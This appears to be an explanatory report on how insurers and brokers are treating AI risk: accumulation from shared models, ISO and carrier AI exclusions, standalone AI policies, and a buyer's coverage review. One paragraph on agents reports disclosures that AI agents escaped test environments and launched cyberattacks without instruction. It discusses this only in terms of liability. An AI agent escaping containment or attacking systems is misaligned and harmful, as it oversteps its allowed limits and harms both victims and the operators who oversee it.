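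In a March 2026 publication, Guy Carpenter acknowledged that AI "may create new single points of failure". But it thought an interruption would not necessarily cause major cyber losses, because companies mostly used AI to gain efficiency or stand out from competitors. It also advised starting to model silent AI. That advice makes sense even if cyber losses stay moderate, because a model of cyber policies misses the losses that fall on other policies.

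Gallagher Re, a rival reinsurance broker, gave a stronger warning that month. Its paper *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, argues that AI depends on a small number of model providers. The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks* quotes the paper's warning that a critical flaw in one popular model "could trigger claims across thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously". Unlike a hurricane, which damages one region, a flawed model could cause losses in any country or industry that uses it.

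Gallagher Re wrote the paper in association with MIT and Testudo. Testudo sells AI liability insurance at Lloyd's, so it benefits if buyers think their existing cover is inadequate. The other participants also have commercial interests, since Gallagher Re sells reviews of silent AI exposure, Marsh Re sells accumulation studies and CyberCube sells models.

The two brokers disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly describing different accidents. McCauley's reasons apply best to an outage, when customers lose access to a model and some of them lose income. Gallagher Re is more concerned with a model that keeps running and gives many users the same bad answer. That risk depends little on whether companies could work without the model for a day, so the 2025 argument doesn't rule it out. But "simultaneously" may overstate how quickly the claims would arrive. Users might receive the bad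 answers in the same week, and their customers might then discover the harm and sue over several years.

There is little evidence about either kind of accident. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. The outage shows how much businesses depend on shared technology, but not what happens when a shared model gives bad answers. Laux and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. Under pressure from the US government, it became unavailable to all its users three days later, and it returned on 1 July. They report no insured losses, but few companies could have come to depend on the model in three days.

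Opinion has moved towards Gallagher Re's position since 2025, including at one of the modelling firms that McCauley cited. Laux and colleagues now write that a handful of models "sit underneath thousands of organizations" and that one flaw or bad update could spread across many of those organizations. In September 2026 Cordonnier and Davis of Marsh Re told insurers to check their models for common single points of failure, though their main concern was attackers using AI to find weaknesses in widely used software.

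McCauley's conclusion was based on how companies used AI in 2025, and insurers have no easy way to check whether the conclusion still holds. According to Laux and colleagues, an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily learn what the company uses it for. A questionnaire would help, but they expect many of the answers to be wrong or soon out of date.

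## What does Marsh advise on wording, and are insurers following it?

Marsh asks insurers not to remove a policy's core cover just because AI played a part in causing a loss, to amend existing contracts before writing new ones, and to keep the language simple. In its third myth article, Marsh advises insurers to check which older exclusions already apply and state what else they need to know to underwrite the risk before they consider a new exclusion. It suggests they ask how to quantify that risk without a loss history and whether to update their pricing methods. It also objects to endorsements that refer to "AI" in general. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for more than a decade, so a general clause aimed at chatbots could remove cover that a bank has long had under its technology policy.

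Marsh concedes that generative AI may eventually need separate treatment, and it asks insurers to keep the risk in existing lines only "where possible". Its articles contain no sample clause, so an insurer that agrees with Marsh would still have to work out the wording. Presumably Marsh would accept an exclusion that removes only losses the policy was not meant to cover. For example, a general liability insurer could exclude claims that a model missed a guaranteed accuracy rate, because a missed guarantee is not an injury.

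### The October 2026 earnings call

Saini reported that John Doyle and Nick Studer defended this position on Marsh's results call on 15 October 2026. Doyle called for a more nuanced approach than a broad exclusion. He said Marsh was "not trying to poke insurers" but wanted to have a thoughtful discussion of how AI might change their exposures and to better understand "how these risks aggregate".

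Studer, who became head of Marsh Risk on 1 April according to Marsh (2026), described two categories of AI risk and a possible third. In the first, AI is an "elaboration or an evolution of an existing risk or peril". Studer said it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of such losses, and that excluding them would lead to uncertainty, contention and gaps in cover. The second category consists of risks that expose gaps in existing products and create opportunities to adapt them. The third would contain only risks that the insurance market has never contemplated.

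The point about unbundling is more practical than anything in Marsh's articles. Suppose a law firm's trainee researches a question with AI, rewrites the answer and gives it to a partner, who signs it. If the advice is wrong, nobody may be able to tell how much of the mistake came from the AI. If an exclusion depended on AI's role, the insurer and the law firm would have to argue over how much the AI contributed.

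AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are the hard case for the third category. Saini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction. For the victim this is still a cyberattack, so a cyber policy that covers break-ins should cover it much as it would an attack by a human intruder. Coverage is less clear for the company that ran the agent. Nobody there intended the attack, and if the company took reasonable precautions it may not have been negligent, so a policy that covers negligence may not pay. A cyber policy that requires unauthorized access may also not cover damage an agent does with access the company gave it.

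These problems look more like Studer's second category than a third one, because insurers could fix them by changing a definition or dropping the negligence requirement. Marsh's claim that there is no new class of risk applies only to generative AI, and the third myth article lists agentic AI among the technologies that may pose new risks.

Marsh's earlier remarks about insurers were calmer. In Insurance Day's *Insurers quiz businesses over AI risks*, Gregory Van den Top of Marsh said that insurers were asking more questions about AI but had not yet introduced exclusions. Exclusions existed by April 2026, but Lerner's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* reports that Greg Eskins, who leads cyber products at Marsh Risk, still thought the market had been restrained in taking drastic action.

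### What the new exclusions remove

The best-known exclusions are three optional forms from ISO, the American drafting body. They took effect in January 2026, and Verisk, ISO's parent company, describes them in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The insurers Berkley and Hamilton have written their own exclusions.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes |
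|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage and listed wrongs such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the listed wrongs, if they arise out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, as a separate coverage part | Bodily injury and property damage, if they arise out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', fiduciary and some other liability policies | Claims arising out of the use, deployment or development of any AI, or out of statements about AI |
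| Hamilton's exclusion | Professional liability | Claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI |

"Completed operations" means work that a contractor has finished, such as a roof that leaks a year later.

The definitions matter as much as the list of losses. Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition clearly includes a chatbot but probably not a camera system that only sorts good parts from bad, although an insurer could argue that labeling a part "bad" is a response.

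Berkley's definition is much broader, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* points out that, read literally, this could include tools companies have used for years. Marsh complained about this overbreadth, which the ISO forms mostly avoid by naming only generative AI.

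*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to the Lloyd's Market Association, includes a specimen "absolute" exclusion with the same definition. The exclusion applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", so a claim could fall outside the policy because of a stranger's use of AI. It excludes claims over the policyholder's failure to detect content that a third party made with AI, which could include a deepfake, and claims over a chatbot's promises or representations. A policy with this clause would not cover a claim like the one against Air Canada.

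### Affirmative wording and standalone policies

Some insurers have come closer to following Marsh's advice. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October 2026 that some British insurers were moving from implied AI cover to affirmative language across major commercial lines, while American insurers were still focusing on exclusions.

Cyber insurers on both sides of the Atlantic had started earlier. Lerner reports that Coalition introduced an endorsement in 2024 confirming cover for AI-related security events and for fraudulent instructions sent through deepfakes, and made it part of its basic cyber policy in 2025. In October 2025 Axa XL also changed an existing contract, offering an endorsement for businesses that develop their own generative models. It covers contamination of training data, negligent failure to get permission for material such as copyrighted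 work, and liability under the European Union's AI Act.

Affirmative wording can still leave a buyer worse off. Fenwick warns that an endorsement may restrict cover to the scenarios it lists. For example, if a technology policy already covers any negligent software error and the insurer adds an endorsement naming three kinds of AI error, the insurer may later argue that the policy does not cover a fourth. Lockton's *SPOTLIGHT*, from another rival broker, takes a similar view to Marsh, advising that AI-specific language is often unnecessary and sometimes inadvisable. Kara Higginbotham of the insurer Zurich North America also told Lerner that most policies need no amendment for AI.

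Lockton's reinsurance arm took a different line in February 2026, when it called for dedicated AI insurance, according to Abbott (2026), in *Lockton Re calls for clearer classification of AI risk*. A small market for it already exists, and Lockton describes several of the products:

- Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model falls short of an agreed level of performance, among other losses.
- Armilla covers claims by third parties over model errors, hallucinations, data leaks without a breach, and property damage.
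- Testudo covers damages from the use of generative AI, including intellectual property infringement and physical property damage.
- Relm sells a "wrap" policy that sits above a company's other policies and can pay when they reach their limits or do not respond.
- Mayflower Specialty offers a policy that takes over when a directors', employment or professional liability insurer denies an AI-related claim.

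Some of these fit Marsh's advice better than others. A guarantee of model performance covers something that ordinary liability policies do not. Mayflower's second policy mainly restores cover that other insurers have excluded, so a buyer who needs it pays two premiums for cover that one policy might have provided.

### How many policies carry the exclusions?

Nobody has published a count. The most detailed figures come from a review of state filings by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). ISO published six standard generative AI exclusion forms in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later. By 31 July 2026, there were 4,078 records of such filings across 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were already in force. Nearly all the records (3,955) concerned types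 of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

A filing lets an insurer use a form in a state. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, whether it attaches the form to no policies or to 100,000. The title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, therefore goes beyond its evidence, since the figure it cites is the same 2,369 records. ("CGL" is commercial general liability.) The article does show that several large insurers, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

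Chubb's inclusion on that list is awkward for Marsh because Chubb shares its view that AI multiplies risks insurers already cover. An insurer can hold that view and still want the option to exclude some of those risks. In April, John Farley of Gallagher told Lerner that only "a few carriers" were starting to adopt the ISO exclusions, and Lockton still calls AI-specific exclusions the exception. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July, expected insurers to start using the filed exclusions soon, but thought the extent of their use might stay unclear until policies came up for renewal.

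### How far does "arising out of" reach?

CG 40 47 excludes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI, according to Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. An insurer can read those words as requiring only some causal connection. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision. If that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply, however small the AI's share of the project.

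If a contractor's AI tool specifies a beam that is too thin and the beam falls on someone, the injury plainly arises out of the tool's output. If the contractor used AI only to write the invoice, the injury would have happened anyway and the exclusion should not apply. The difficult cases are in between, such as when the tool suggested the thin beam and an engineer checked the figures and approved it. The insurer would then emphasize the tool's suggestion, while the contractor would argue that the engineer approved the beam.

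Policyholder Pulse sets out several arguments for buyers. American courts read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and some have found cover where the injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct. If a lawsuit mixes AI allegations with others that the policy may cover, the insurer must generally defend the whole suit. Courts have also often refused to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover. This argument is probably strongest for a business that uses AI in nearly everything it does and has an absolute exclusion in its professional liability policy. It is weaker against CG 40 47, because a general liability policy with that form still covers claims by visitors who slip on a wet floor.

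### The chatbot example with CG 40 47 attached

With no AI wording in its policies, the invented software firm had a fair case that general liability covered Customer A's $400,000 of damaged machines and the worker's $600,000 injury claim. If the insurer adds CG 40 47 at renewal and the same thing happens, the firm could lose the claim even if it wins the argument about professional services, because A followed an instruction from a generative AI chatbot. The firm could still argue that the harm had another cause, such as the same mistake in a printed manual that a person wrote. Without another cause, the general liability policy is unlikely to pay. The technology policy typically excludes injury and damage, so the full $1,000,000 may be uninsured.

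Customer B's $500,000 of lost orders and Customer C's $200,000 data claim fall under the technology and cyber policies, which CG 40 47 does not change. The most the firm could recover drops from $1.7 million to $700,000, before deductibles. If the technology insurer also added an absolute exclusion, B's claim would be excluded too, leaving $200,000. Fenwick calls this overlap of exclusions in several policies "stacking".

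Marsh objects to such exclusions because the firm could have claimed the $1,000,000 under general liability if a human engineer had made the same mistake.

A standalone policy might replace the lost coverage, but coverage for the worker's claim would be the hardest part to replace. Of the AI policies that Lockton describes, only Relm's wrap expressly lists bodily injury. Trades Coverage's review also found no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by the state where it sells the policy. By contrast, businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in general liability policies.

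### The insurers' case, and Marsh's interest

Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have little loss history on which to base prices, and one fault in an AI system can produce many claims quickly. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. The example shows how losses can accumulate, but it offers little support for CG 40 47, whose definition may not cover vision systems.

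Marsh has a better answer on data than on accumulation. It accepts that limited loss data makes pricing harder, but replies that insurers faced the same difficulty with the internet, the cloud and other new technologies. Waiting for data is also circular, because an insurer that excludes AI losses will learn little about their cost from claims. On accumulation, Doyle asked for better understanding, which does not yet answer the concern. Insurers could use a sublimit, which is milder than an exclusion and caps what a policy pays for one kind of loss. If a shared flaw caused a full loss on 1,000 policies with $1 million limits, the insurer would owe $1 billion. With a $100,000 sublimit for AI losses, it would owe $100 million, and each buyer would keep some cover.

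Marsh has a commercial reason to play down accumulation. It earns its money by arranging insurance, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marsh Q3 2026* (2026) put the group's revenue at $6.86 billion for the third quarter, with Marsh Risk up 10% from a year earlier. Its clients want broad cover at a low price, and if an insurer charges too little for AI risk, the insurer bears the loss, not Marsh.

Brokers also earn money by placing new policies, so Marsh could profit if insurers widely excluded AI from existing policies and then sold standalone AI cover. Its preference for amending existing contracts goes against that incentive, which makes the advice somewhat more credible. The advice may still suit Marsh in other ways, for example by pleasing large clients who don't want to buy another policy.

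### A coverage review for buyers

Marsh gives buyers the outline of a review, and law firms and other brokers supply most of the detail on wording.

1. List the company's uses of AI. Marsh recommends an inventory of models in its second myth article. Fenwick's advice extends this to tools that managers may overlook, such as public chatbots that employees use at work and AI features inside a supplier's software.

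2. Match possible losses to policies. Marsh suggests testing realistic scenarios against existing limits, and Lockton carries out similar "coverage mapping" for its clients. Fenwick adds that the buyer should consider how a claimant would frame each claim.

3. Read definitions, exclusions and endorsements together. Marsh's test about AI's place among the causes applies here, but the closer reading comes from the lawyers: Fenwick recommends comparing how each policy defines AI and checking whether exclusions overlap. Policyholder Pulse advises looking at earlier years too, since an older "occurrence" policy, which covers injury during its term even if the claim comes later, may have no AI exclusion.

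4. Negotiate the wording before renewal. Marsh's preference is to amend the existing contract. Policyholder Pulse suggests asking the insurer to drop the exclusion, narrow its definition or add a carve-back, which restores part of the cover. The software firm could ask for CG 40 48 in place of CG 40 47 and so keep its cover for injury and damage. If the insurer refuses, Fenwick suggests considering a captive, an insurance company that the business itself owns, to cover the gap.

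5. Document the controls. Marsh sorts these into technical measures such as monitoring, processes that make someone accountable, and training for staff. Lockton expects insurers to ask which AI tools a company has approved and who may use them, and Hopkins would have them ask who checks the output and with what qualifications. The answers need to be accurate, because, as Policyholder Pulse warns, they may come under scrutiny again in a dispute over a claim.
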